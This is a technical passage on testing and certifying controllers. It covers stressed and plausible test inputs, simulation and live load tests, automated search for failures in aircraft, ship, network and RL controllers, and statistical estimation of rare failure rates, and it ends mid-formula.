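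Weiser used an automated search to find the worst combinations for a solar aircraft. He then ran 3,000 simulated flights with each of four sets of aerodynamic characteristics and centre of gravity, varying the altitude, speed and gust. The aircraft broke its maximum-speed limit only with the set that the search had picked for that limit, and the same was true of its stall limit, so gusts alone were not enough to break either. The choice of set made no visible difference to whether the aircraft broke its vertical-load limit, which depended on the gust, altitude and speed. The three worst gusts took 14, 58 and 90 metres to reach their peak, so none was at either end of the permitted range of 5 to 100 metres.

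### Testing the recovery

Suppose that the service admits every request and that 120 arrive each second for 60 seconds. The backlog at the end is 1,200. The time it takes to clear depends on what arrives next:

clearing time = backlog / (capacity − later arrivals)

The queue clears in 2 minutes at 90 arrivals a second but takes 20 minutes at 99, although the overload lasted only one minute. If a second one-minute surge starts ten minutes into that longer recovery, 600 requests are still waiting and the queue grows to 1,800.

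A test that stops when the overload stops would miss most of the harm. Requests spend a total of 36,000 seconds in the backlog during the surge. During the recovery, they spend another 72,000 seconds there at 90 arrivals a second, or 720,000 at 99. The recovery therefore accounts for two thirds of the waiting in the first case and 95% in the second.

The failure rule could also hide this. In an hour with one such surge and 90 arrivals a second the rest of the time, the mean response time is a little over 0.4 seconds, so the hour passes even though some requests waited 12 seconds. A claim about recovery needs its own limit, such as requiring the queue to fall below 20 within five minutes of the end of any one-minute surge.

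The test should continue until the queue has returned to its earlier level and stayed there. It also needs a time limit, since retries can keep a service overloaded indefinitely. Tests near capacity need more than one run. With random arrivals and service times, the recovery at 90 would typically vary by about 15 seconds from run to run, but the 20-minute recovery at 99 would vary by about eight minutes.

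### Which inputs are plausible

Testing a controller on an input that could never occur wastes effort, and any resulting failure is easy to dismiss. Four kinds of evidence can help testers decide which inputs to include.

Test design starts with physical limits. If the network link in front of the service can carry only 400 requests a second, there is no point in testing the service at 1,000. Mandrioli and colleagues limited the drone's movements to 6 metres, the size of a large room, because people mostly fly it indoors.

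Stressed test inputs need realistic rates of change as well as realistic levels. If a service can complete at most 1,000 requests in ten seconds, a queue of 1,200 cannot disappear in that time unless something discards requests. Arrivals can jump almost instantly, for example when an app notifies all its users, whereas the temperature of a large transformer can only change gradually.

Measurements must also be consistent with each other. If the service admits 120 requests a second and completes 100, the queue reading should rise by 20 a second. A test that holds the reading steady simulates a broken sensor, which is worth testing, but the tester should record it as a sensor fault. Other variables are linked less strictly. The European gust rule that Weiser adapted makes longer gusts stronger, so at a given altitude his 5-metre gust has only about 61% of the peak speed of a 100-metre one.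 Varying length and strength separately would have produced gusts that are unrealistic under the rule.

Tests should go at least as far as past extremes, such as 130 arrivals a second if that was the rate in the busiest minute on record. But the record shouldn't be the upper limit. The overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal, for example, had no precedent in earlier blackouts.

Judgements of plausibility can still be wrong. Engineers had found the Gripen's loss of control in simulation and dismissed it because they thought nobody would fly like that. It's safer to keep such a result in the record, with the reason it was considered implausible, so that someone can reconsider it if the aircraft or its pilots change.

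### Stresses nobody imagined and tests nobody could pass

Engineers can only design the stresses they think of, and listing their assumptions only partly addresses this serious limitation, because the list may be incomplete. Mandrioli and colleagues still found failures they had not specifically looked for, including the drone's collisions with the ground, by running a broad range of inputs and checking general relations between the results. They also found that the plane strayed from its path in some aircraft tests when a steady climb levelled off, though they could not identify the cause. A tester who writes one input for each known failure would be less likely to find these cases. However, the study's inputs were all repeating patterns applied to one controller at a time, so the method would not find failures that require a mode change or an interaction between two controllers. Automated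 search can widen the range of inputs further, though people still choose what it can vary.

Some extreme inputs are too much for any controller, but a failure on them can still show where the operating domain has to end. For example, some test gusts were too quick for the controls of Weiser's aircraft. He doubted that further tuning would help, and concluded that the aircraft should not be allowed to fly in such strong gusts.

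Other inputs are fair tests only if the requirement is achievable. The controller can't serve every arrival at 120 a second, but the test can require it to return to normal promptly after the surge. Some automated searches compare the controller's result with the best achievable one, which distinguishes a bad controller from an impossible task.

### Simulation, real hardware and live traffic

Simulation suits most of this work because it is cheap and safe. Weiser's full set of designed tests takes about two hours on a 16-core computer, so he can repeat it after every major change to the software.

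A simulated test can violate a design assumption only if the simulator's model doesn't make the same assumption. If the simulated motors have no maximum thrust, for example, they will never saturate, whatever the input. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore needed more detailed models than control engineers normally use, and many publicly available models were too simple. In earlier work, they had compared their drone model with the real drone and found similar flight behaviour.

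The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real control computer runs its real software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the commands. This becomes necessary when a failure could depend on missed deadlines, number formats or the electrical connections. It would have been the natural way to test Ariane 5's motion-measuring unit. The simulator has to run in real time, so 299 hours of stressed operation take about twelve and a half days on one test rig.

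Only a live load test can reveal behaviour that nobody put in the model, such as how real client software retries or what happens to a shared cache. The operator sends artificial requests to the running service, preferably to an isolated part of it, and increases them gradually, with a rule for when to stop. Stopping may not end the overload if clients are already retrying, so the operator needs a working way to shed load before the test begins. Deliberately overloading a live system is reasonable for an online shop but not for a national power grid.

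Live tests also help check the simulator, because small errors in it become large ones near a limit. For example, the simulator might assume a capacity of 100 requests a second when the real capacity is 98.

| Admitted per second | Simulated response time | Real response time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 21 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms | 125 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 333 ms |
| 97 | 333 ms | 1 second |

The simulator would look accurate to most people at 50 requests a second, where its response time differs from the real service's by less than one millisecond, but at 97 it passes an hour-long test that the real service fails. It also underestimates recovery time. After a minute at 120 requests a second, followed by 97, the simulated queue clears in 400 seconds and the real one in 1,320. The tester should therefore compare the simulator with the real service as close to capacity as is safe, and repeat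 the stressed tests at the lowest capacity consistent with the measurements.

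## Searching automatically for conditions in which the controller fails

Someone designing stressed inputs by hand might get through a few dozen load profiles. A search program can try thousands, and it can use the result of each run to choose the next. Most of these programs repeat the same loop:

1. Propose a sequence of conditions, such as the arrival rate in each minute of an hour.
2. Run the controller and the system together under those conditions.
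3. Score the run, usually by how close it came to a failure.
4. Use the score to adjust the proposal, and return to step 1.

The aim is falsification, so one failing run is enough. A score that records only pass or fail can't guide the search until the program happens to find a failure. Suppose a version of the admission controller admits every request, and that 90 requests arrive each second except in busy minutes, when 120 do. With no busy minutes, the mean response time for the hour is 0.1 seconds. With one it is about 0.43 seconds, and with two in a row it is about 1.4 seconds, which exceeds the 0.5-second limit. The first two hours both pass, but the margin below the limit shrinks from 0.4 seconds to 0.07, so a score that records the margin can direct the program to add another busy minute.

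Some programs make small random changes to the test conditions and keep those that improve the score. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a second learned policy chooses the conditions and earns a reward when the controller under test fails or comes close to failing. The score or reward determines which failures the program searches for, and the tester has to limit the search to plausible inputs, as with designed tests.

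### The smallest safety margin

The simplest objective is to make the margin as small as possible. *Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections in a Fly-By-Wire Control Law*, by Braun, Steffensen and colleagues, does this for a simulated turboprop aircraft. The aircraft's control law includes a protection that should keep the load on the wings within limits however the pilot moves the stick. A program searches for the combination of stick movements and vertical gusts that makes the load as large as possible.

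Three stick positions and three gust strengths at each of 20 moments give 9²⁰ possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion, which is too many to simulate one by one. Earlier searches simplified the problem by linearising the aircraft and its controls, but a linear model leaves out actuator saturation and switching between control modes. Braun and colleagues instead use deep Q-learning on the full simulation. A neural network learns to estimate how much reward will eventually follow each combination of stick position and gust strength available at a given moment. The program mostly picks the combination with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

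The search also excludes stick movements with no operational relevance, because the worst manoeuvre it finds might be one that no pilot would fly, and this would hide more serious problems in ordinary flying. Given the Gripen accidents, it would be safer to run the search both with and without this restriction.

Braun and colleagues argue that a control law that passes in the worst case does not need tests under milder conditions. This argument applies only if the program has found the true worst case, which a learning program does not guarantee.

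Without tight limits, this objective also favours the most extreme inputs available. If the search on the admission service can use up to 400 arrivals a second, it will probably return 400 for the whole hour, which is of little use for finding out whether an ordinary busy afternoon could cause a failure.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. Researchers first used it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most probable ways for two planes to collide. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the method and apply it to ships. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation at that step, the objective is:

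maximise Pr(x₀ | s₀) × Pr(x₁ | s₁) × … over all steps, provided that the run ends in a failure

The search program receives a reward at each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rewards can add up.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log Pr(xₜ given sₜ) |
| The run ends in a failure | R, which is zero or a positive bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the distance by which it missed a failure |

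The logarithm of an unlikely disturbance's probability is very negative, so the program learns to avoid that disturbance unless it helps cause a failure. The miss distance d guides the program before it has found any failure.

Whether the program learns to cause failures can depend on the size of d relative to the other rewards. Suppose R is zero and one minute in 10,000 is busy, independently of the others. Each busy minute then adds log 0.0001, or −9.2, to the score, and ordinary minutes add almost nothing. If d is in seconds, an hour with no busy minutes scores −0.4, an hour with one scores −9.3, and an hour with two, which fails, scores −18.4. The program would learn to avoid busy minutes. If d is in milliseconds, the scores are −400, −79 and −18, and the program would learn to cause the failure.

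The result also depends on the probabilities the tester assigns. If busy minutes are independent, two in a row are as likely as two that are half an hour apart. If half of all busy minutes are immediately followed by another, a two-minute surge scores −10.6 and two separate one-minute surges score −19.8. The program would then report the longer surge as the main danger. Data on rare surges are scarce, so the failure reported as most likely is only the most likely under the tester's model.

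For a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system, the disturbances are the movements of other ships. In earlier work, the search program set these ships' accelerations at frequent, fixed intervals, which could produce unrealistically erratic courses. A later version chose waypoints instead, and picked a new one only after a ship had reached the previous one. The courses were more realistic, but the program found only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues therefore let the program control several ships at once. They also gave it a memory, because the simulator combines sealed components from different suppliers and reveals only part of its state. Situations that look identical in the visible part can develop differently, and remembering recent events helps the program distinguish them.

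### Predicted failure

If failures are very rare and each run only passes or fails, there is no margin or miss distance to use. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the controller is to fail. A good controller produces too few failures to learn from, so they used records of the same controller from earlier in its training, when it failed more often.

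The search draws many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until something fails. Scoring a candidate takes far less computation than running it. The researchers tested five controllers on each of two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to avoid hitting the walls of a racetrack, and the starting condition was the track's shape. In the other, a humanoid figure had to stay standing from a given pose.

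| Task | Random runs to first failure | Runs with the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The run counts are also medians. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing on the driving task and 61 times faster on the humanoid. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one humanoid failure, which is more runs than it took to train the controller. A team that spent less time testing than training could easily have concluded that the humanoid never fell.

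The method assumes that weaker versions of the controller fail in ways related to the final one. The predictor doesn't need to estimate how often the final controller fails, only to rank conditions by difficulty. Uesato and colleagues accept that the method will not work if the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. It would suit the admission controller poorly. That controller's training never included a stressed hour, so its early versions had no stressed failures for the predictor to learn from. Even with a perfect predictor, the search would have to draw roughly 30,000 random hours, as calculated earlier, to be likely to include a stressed one, although it would have to simulate only those predicted most likely to cause a failure.

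In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with a predictor trained on a different controller and correct it as test results come in. In their main experiments, four of every five tests started from conditions that the predictor rated dangerous. The fifth was random, to keep the search from staying in one familiar region. The predictors improved on all three simulated tasks after 150,000 tests on each. Their average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well they ranked failing conditions above the rest, rose from 0.12 to 0.59 on one task but only from 0.18 to 0.27 on another. On the third, average precision reached 0.156 with the random tests and 0.127 without them.

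Yang and colleagues point out that the random tests guarantee that the search will eventually reach every kind of failure. This could take a very long time. If a fifth of 150,000 tests were random, those 30,000 tests would include about three stressed hours in the admission service.

### The largest regret

A run can go badly because no controller could do well in those conditions or because the controller made poor decisions. Regret is the gap between the controller's score and the best score achievable under the same conditions, so it can be used to tell these cases apart. For example, the score for an hour could be the average number of requests served per second, or zero if the hour fails.

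| Simulated hour | Best achievable score | Controller's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total outage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two busy minutes in a row, every request admitted | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Steady 90 arrivals a second, only 60 admitted | 90 | 60 | 30 |

A search for the smallest margin would select the outage, from which an engineer would learn nothing about the controller. It would also miss the last hour, when the mean response time is only 25 milliseconds because the controller is refusing a third of its customers.

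Hè and colleagues built a tool called ReGuard that searches for the largest regret. For a scenario e, meaning a sequence of network conditions, it calculates:

regret(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e)

J is the expected total reward over the scenario. The outer search is a learned policy that sets the conditions step by step within limits the operator chooses, such as a maximum packet loss or a maximum rate of change in bandwidth. Nobody can calculate the best achievable result for every scenario, so ReGuard's inner comparison runs a portfolio of standard controllers under the same conditions and uses the best result as an approximation. Each controller gets its own copy of the network because its actions change the queues.

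The researchers tested ReGuard on three learned controllers. They compared Sage, the congestion controller mentioned earlier, with the conventional controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. They compared Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds, with three simple rules, one of which sends each job wherever it will finish soonest. Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for each chunk of a streamed video, was compared with a program that is given the bandwidth for the next few chunks and tries every sequence of quality levels. No real controller has that information, so some of Pensieve's regret was unavoidable.

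| Controller | Average gap on ordinary traces | Largest average gap from another search method | Average gap with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (log score) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7% | 43.5% |

The ordinary traces came from sources such as home broadband, mobile networks and links between cities. A tester who used only those traces would have found almost nothing wrong with Sage or Park. For Pensieve and Sage, random sampling across the whole permitted range was the best of the other methods and did better than three purpose-built tools. It is also much easier to set up, so it is a good first step.

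The paper's abstract gives ReGuard's gaps as between 57% and 6 times larger than those from the strongest alternatives, and its results section gives 1.6 to 7.0 times. These figures mostly match, since Sage's gap was 57% larger, or about 1.6 times as large, and Park's was 6.2 times as large. The 7.0 is for Pensieve after undoing the logarithm, and the abstract seems to leave it out. The abstract's "43–64% performance loss" also fits only Sage and Park.

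### What went wrong in the three controllers

Besides overreacting to occasional losses, Sage was slow to recover from drops in bandwidth. In one scenario, the link's capacity dropped from 150 megabits a second to 5. Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11, and took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier level. BBR did so within 50 milliseconds. A quick rebound may not help while the link is still slow, because the extra packets would mostly sit in a queue. The recovery after the longest slow period is stronger evidence, because capacity was back at 150 megabits a second. BBR allowed more than 1,000 packets in transit within a second, while Sage took almost two seconds to allow more than 100.

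Park was biased towards slow servers. In ReGuard's scenarios, it sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% in ordinary workloads, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of its decisions. The cluster had spare capacity, and the problem came from the mixture of large and small jobs, so a test plan that only raised the total load might never have exposed it.

Pensieve chose picture quality that the connection could not support. When bandwidth was scarce, it chose bitrates averaging 423 kilobits a second, compared with 301 for the reference. But some of these scenarios were barely usable for any controller. In the most extreme mismatch, the link carried one kilobit a second, so one second of the lowest-quality video would take five minutes to arrive.

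Regret can be large even when conditions are bad for every controller if the penalty for doing badly has no limit, although Hè and colleagues say it stays small in such conditions. Pensieve's reward drops by 4.3 points for each second of stalled video, and a log score of 4.84 corresponds to a gap of about 69,000 points. If the gap uses the same units as the reward, it equals more than four hours of extra stalling. Two controllers can both be useless and still be thousands of points apart, so a search for high regret also needs sensible limits on the conditions.

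### A lower bound on how bad the controller can be

ReGuard's guarantee concerns the difference between the regret it finds and the worst regret anywhere in the permitted range:

worst regret − regret found ≤ ε + δ

The first error term, ε, is how far the outer search falls short of the highest measurable regret. The second, δ, is how far the portfolio falls short of the best achievable result in the worst scenario.

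The proof starts with the scenario that the search returns. The true regret there is at least as large as the measured regret, because no member of the portfolio can beat the best achievable result. That measured regret is at most ε below the measured regret in the worst scenario, which is in turn at most δ below the true regret in the worst scenario. Adding the two shortfalls gives the formula.

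Suppose a search on the admission service finds an hour with a regret of 30 requests a second, and that ε is 5 and δ is 3. The worst regret then lies between 30 and 38. The lower bound requires only the run, repeated often enough to average out chance. The upper bound requires values for ε and δ, which nobody knows in practice. Hè and colleagues state that their theorem is conditional, and they do not claim that a learning program will achieve any particular ε. ReGuard can therefore certify that a controller is at least this bad, which is useful to someone deciding whether to reject it, but it cannot certify an upper limit on the regret.

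If a search finds no regret, the formula bounds the worst regret only by ε + δ, which could be any size. Searches for the other three objectives have the same problem. Some failures give no warning as the search approaches them. In an overflow like Ariane 5's, the software works when the number is 32,767 and fails when it is 32,768, so the margin to an external limit may look the same until the failure happens. If such a failure occupies a millionth of the permitted range, 100,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of hitting it.

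A search can also miss a failure because the conditions it is allowed to try do not include the ones that cause it. The once-a-minute controller described earlier failed when arrivals alternated between 60 and 120 requests a second. A search that varies only a steady hourly arrival rate will never produce that pattern, however much computing it uses.

A tester can get some idea of how well a search finds failures by planting faults in the controller. One version of the admission controller might never refuse a request, another might react a minute late, and a third might read a missing measurement as zero. A day of searching the real controller without finding a failure is more encouraging if the search found nine of ten planted faults within a day than if it found two. This still doesn't give a value for ε, since real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The zero-failure formula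 doesn't apply to these runs, just as it doesn't apply to designed tests.

### Finding different failures

Once a program has found a failure, small variations on it usually score well too, so the program may report a hundred failing hours that all have the same cause. An engineer would learn more from three failures with different causes.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for failures when each real test takes many resources but a rough substitute, such as a simulator, takes few. The method groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and favours new scenarios outside the clusters or on the boundary between them. Among these, it keeps the scenarios in which it predicts the controller will fail. It bases these predictions on both the real results so far and the substitute's results,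 giving the substitute more weight where the two agree closely. It then spreads each batch of tests across the remaining candidates.

One experiment tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, and allowed each method only 30 tests. About a fifth of the new method's tests produced failures in the most severe category, while a competing method found none. The researchers ran this experiment only twice, so the difference could partly be luck.

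Another experiment, on recognising vehicles in road images, measured what variety costs. "Spread" here is the average distance between the failures found.

| Version of the method | Tests that found at least a moderate failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without either step that encourages variety | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Variety only, without predicting failures | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

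When variety was encouraged, the search found a quarter fewer moderate failures, but they were much more spread out. The differences among severe failures are too small to conclude much from. For certification, giving up some failures for more variety is probably worthwhile, because the first failure of each kind disproves the claim or reveals a new weakness, and finding many more of the same kind adds little.

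Distance between scenarios is an imperfect measure of how much they differ, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on describing scenarios so that distance is meaningful. If each scenario is described as a minute-by-minute list of arrivals, a surge in minute 5 is far from the same surge in minute 50, although both might expose the same slow reaction. A tester could also compare how the controller behaves, for example by grouping failures by whether it refused too few requests, refused them too late or kept refusing after the surge.

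### Correcting the controller with rules

Another way to find different failures is to fix the worst one and search again. ReGuard does this with simple rules that adjust the controller's decisions without changing its neural network.

ReGuard writes the rules by comparing the controller with the best reference in each high-regret scenario. It labels the controller's decisions as too aggressive, too cautious or not clearly wrong, then looks for conditions associated with each label. The thresholds come from ordinary operation. One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is in its highest 5%, delay is in its lowest quarter and the recent delivery rate is in its lowest 10%. Losses alone might mean congestion, but with delay this low there is probably no queue, so the rule increases the sending rate by a fixed step. For Pensieve and Park, the rules exclude certain quality levels or servers, and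 the controller uses its highest-ranked option among the rest. If no rule applies, the controller's decision is left unchanged.

The first round of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park, on scenarios that ReGuard had not used to write them. The rules also helped in scenarios from other search methods. Sage's rules removed at least 90% of the gap in scenarios from two of these methods, but Pensieve's removed only 22% in scenarios from a third. On ordinary traces, all three controllers did slightly better than before. Checking the rules takes time, which matters if the computer is already busy. Sage's decisions went from using 41% of their 10-millisecond limit to about 50%.

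ReGuard then searched for failures in the corrected controller, added them to the earlier ones and rewrote the whole set of rules. After three rounds, the average gap it could find had fallen to 1.24 for Pensieve, 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. (The paper gives Park's starting gap as 33.5% in this experiment, not 43.5%.) These reductions are impressive, but the same search program found the failures and measured the improvement, so any failures it is bad at finding would remain in the controller without affecting the result. An independent search of the corrected controller would be a better test.

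### Retraining on the failures

The more obvious remedy is to train the controller further on the scenarios in which it failed. Hè and colleagues tried this with Sage. Retraining recovered only part of the throughput lost in the scenario with occasional losses, and throughput on ordinary traffic fell. Across the retraining experiments, the gap between controller and reference on ordinary traces grew by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15 times for Sage. If the Sage figure applies to its original gap of 1.7%, the retrained controller would be roughly a quarter worse than its reference under ordinary conditions.

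Because a neural network uses the same weights for every input, training Sage to send more in response to isolated losses can also make it send more when the link really is congested. A rule doesn't have this problem because it applies only when its conditions hold.

The comparison may be unfair to retraining, though. The fine-tuning used deliberately difficult scenarios from five search methods, with no mention of ordinary traffic. Sage was fine-tuned on recordings of its own runs in those scenarios, which would contain few examples of the right decision. Yang and colleagues faced similar forgetting when they updated their failure predictor, and they list replaying older data as a standard remedy. Mixing ordinary traffic into the retraining data might have preserved more of Sage's performance.

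Retraining can also fix particular cases without fixing the weakness behind them. Uesato and colleagues reran the conditions in which their humanoid controllers had failed during training. One of the five controllers now passed in all of them, but it still fell from other poses in random tests. A tester should therefore set aside some of the failures before retraining, preferably whole kinds of failure, and use them only to check the result.

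For the admission controller, even a small loss of performance at ordinary loads could outweigh the benefit of retraining on overloads. Suppose retraining makes it refuse 5% of requests at every load, and 50 requests arrive each second on average. It would needlessly refuse about 9,000 requests an hour, or 90 million in 10,000 hours. On average, only one of those hours is stressed, and an hour at 120 arrivals a second brings only 432,000 requests. The retrained controller would still meet its limit on response times, probably more comfortably than before. But it would break the second claim, that it serves at least 90 requests a second whenever that many arrive, because it would serve only 85.5 a second when exactly 90 arrive.

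## Estimating how often the controller will fail

A search program might make the admission controller fail in 700 of 1,000 simulated hours. Because the program picked hours that were likely to cause a failure, this 70% isn't the failure rate to expect in service. A better search program would produce a higher percentage with the same controller. To estimate the rate in service, the tester has to correct for how much more often each kind of hour came up in the tests than it would in service.

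Suppose from here on that the controller admits every request, and so fails in any hour with more than 98 arrivals a second. One stressed hour in five is that busy, so the failure rate in stressed hours is 0.2. If the controller never fails in ordinary hours, its overall failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, which is one failed hour in 50,000, or about one every six years. The tester doesn't know this rate and has to estimate it.

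### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to simulate random hours and count the failures. The relative standard error is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the rate itself. For n independent hours and a failure rate p, it is:

relative standard error = √( (1 − p) / (n × p) )

Estimating a failure rate of 0.00002 per hour with an error of 10% requires about 5 million simulated hours, of which about 100 will fail. If the tester simulates only stressed hours, the failure rate is 0.2 and the same precision takes 400 hours. Multiplying the estimated rate by the share of stressed hours gives the overall rate. At one second of computing per simulated hour, this reduces the work from 58 days to less than seven minutes.

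The saving depends on knowing the share of stressed hours. If the only evidence is three stressed hours in three years of logs, the estimate of that share has a relative error of about 58%, and so does the final estimate, however many stressed hours the tester simulates. The 400 hours also can't show that the controller never fails in ordinary hours. The 3,000 clean hours in the original record are consistent with a failure rate in ordinary hours of up to 0.001, which is fifty times the overall rate in the example. Lowering that limit to 0.00001 would take about 300,000 clean ordinary hours, or three and a half days of computing.

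### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling is the general form of this correction. The tester draws hours from a proposal distribution q, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in the nominal distribution p, and gives each hour x a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs. An hour of kind x comes up with probability q(x) and, if it fails, adds p(x)/q(x). Its average contribution is therefore p(x), and adding up every kind of failing hour gives the failure probability in service:

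average result = sum over failing x of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = sum over failing x of p(x) = P(fail)

This works only if q(x) is above zero for every hour that can occur in service and in which the controller would fail. If half of the test hours are stressed, the weights are as follows.

| Kind of hour | Share in service | Share in tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |
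| Stressed | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

Of 1,000 test hours, about 500 are stressed, and the controller fails in 100 of those. Counting these failures directly would give a failure rate of 10%, 5,000 times too high. Weighting each stressed failure by 0.0002 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.00002. If the controller also failed in a single ordinary hour, that failure would add almost 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the stressed failures together.

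A few large weights can dominate the estimate, so the choice of the sampling distribution q matters. Lipkis and Agogino's *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) gives the ideal q, which draws only failing runs, in proportion to their probability in service. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and one run would be enough. But constructing this q requires knowing the failure probability, which the tester is trying to estimate.

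They also warn that the error can grow much larger when a run consists of many random steps. The weight of an hour with 60 independent minutes is a product of 60 ratios. If each ratio is 10% too large, the product is about 300 times too large. In the worst cases, the estimated probability can exceed 1.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation does not require choosing a good proposal in advance. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) describes it as splitting a rare event into a series of nested events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. Engineers have used the method on problems from fire risk to nuclear plants, and *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies it to disturbances that make a power grid unstable.

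For the admission service, the tester simulates 1,000 random hours and keeps the 100 with the highest mean response times. The lowest response time among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The tester generates more hours above it until there are 1,000 again, keeps the worst 100, and so raises the threshold. The fourth threshold is about 200 milliseconds, which only stressed hours exceed. Of the 1,000 hours above it, about 200 also exceed the 0.5-second limit, so the estimate is:

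0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

If all the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative errors would add up. Each of the first four levels contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, and the last contributes 0.8/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.004. The total is 0.04, for a relative error of 20%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million runs for the same precision. Subset simulation needs only 4,600, by the formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), because each level after the first starts with 100 hours from the level before.

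In practice the error is larger, because the tester cannot directly draw random hours above a threshold and instead generates them with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item is produced from the previous one by a random step. The chain starts with an hour above the threshold. At each step, the tester makes a small random change to the current hour's arrivals. The chain moves to the new hour only if that hour is also above the threshold and passes a random test that keeps improbable hours as rare as they should be. Otherwise the chain repeats the old hour.

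Neighbouring hours in the chain are therefore similar or identical, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The chain moves slowly if the changes are small, and it often stays where it is if they are large, because most large changes fail the test. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) accounts for this with a correlation term at every level except the first, where the runs are independent. If correlation quadrupled the variance at the other four levels, the relative error in the example would be about 36% instead of 20%. Errors can also carry over between levels, since each chain starts from the previous level's results.

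Lipkis and Agogino use a Markov chain differently. They first find a likely failure with adaptive stress testing, then start the chain there so that it doesn't have to search for the failure region. Their toy problem is a drone that drifts up and down at random and fails if it sinks too far. The exact failure probability is 9.9 in a trillion. Their estimate, from about 10 million trials, was 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion trials to produce one failure. The saving is large, but the drone has only five random steps and one obvious way to fail.

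### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces subset simulation's threshold, below which every run is discarded, with a gradual penalty. The penalty makes runs less likely the further they are from failure, and it increases at each stage. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to find which small changes in conditions would make the outcome worse.

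The method estimates how much probability remains from one stage to the next by comparing samples from both stages with a "bridge" distribution that overlaps them. The comparison is most accurate if the stages overlap well, so a neural network reshapes both towards a common bell curve. The researchers compared the method with plain sampling and with adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, using the same number of simulator queries for each (50,000 to 100,000). These are the typical relative errors over ten trials.

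| Test | Approximate failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket landing | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket landing | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing controller | 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing controller | 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

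The gains are large for the first rocket but modest for the hill-climbing car, whose failure region has a very irregular shape. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling on the car because its chains moved through that region poorly. Earlier researchers had formally verified the car's controller for starts from rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight initial velocity.

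Estimating rare failures is useful because controllers with similar average scores can fail at different rates. The two racing controllers had almost the same average scores, 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to do extremely badly. On a separate test problem, plain sampling was more efficient when the failure rate was above about one in 1,000, so the more complex method is worth using only for rarer failures. It also requires gradients, which a simulator of individual requests would not normally provide. The racing experiments had to approximate them with a second model.

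### A confidence bound for weighted tests

A small standard error doesn't by itself give an upper limit with a stated confidence. The binomial method, which extends the zero-failure formula to records with failures, doesn't apply to weighted results. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit for weighted results. The method takes a set of starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe and uses a more realistic simulator to bound the probability of failure within that set.

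A statistical model first learns where failures are likely, choosing most of its tests near the boundary between passing and failing. The tester then draws runs from a mixture:

test distribution = α × targeted distribution + (1 − α) × nominal distribution

The nominal part covers failures outside the targeted region. It also limits the weights, because any condition is at least (1 − α) times as common in the tests as in service, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In an even mixture, α is 0.5 and the largest possible weight is 2. With N runs, the bound is:

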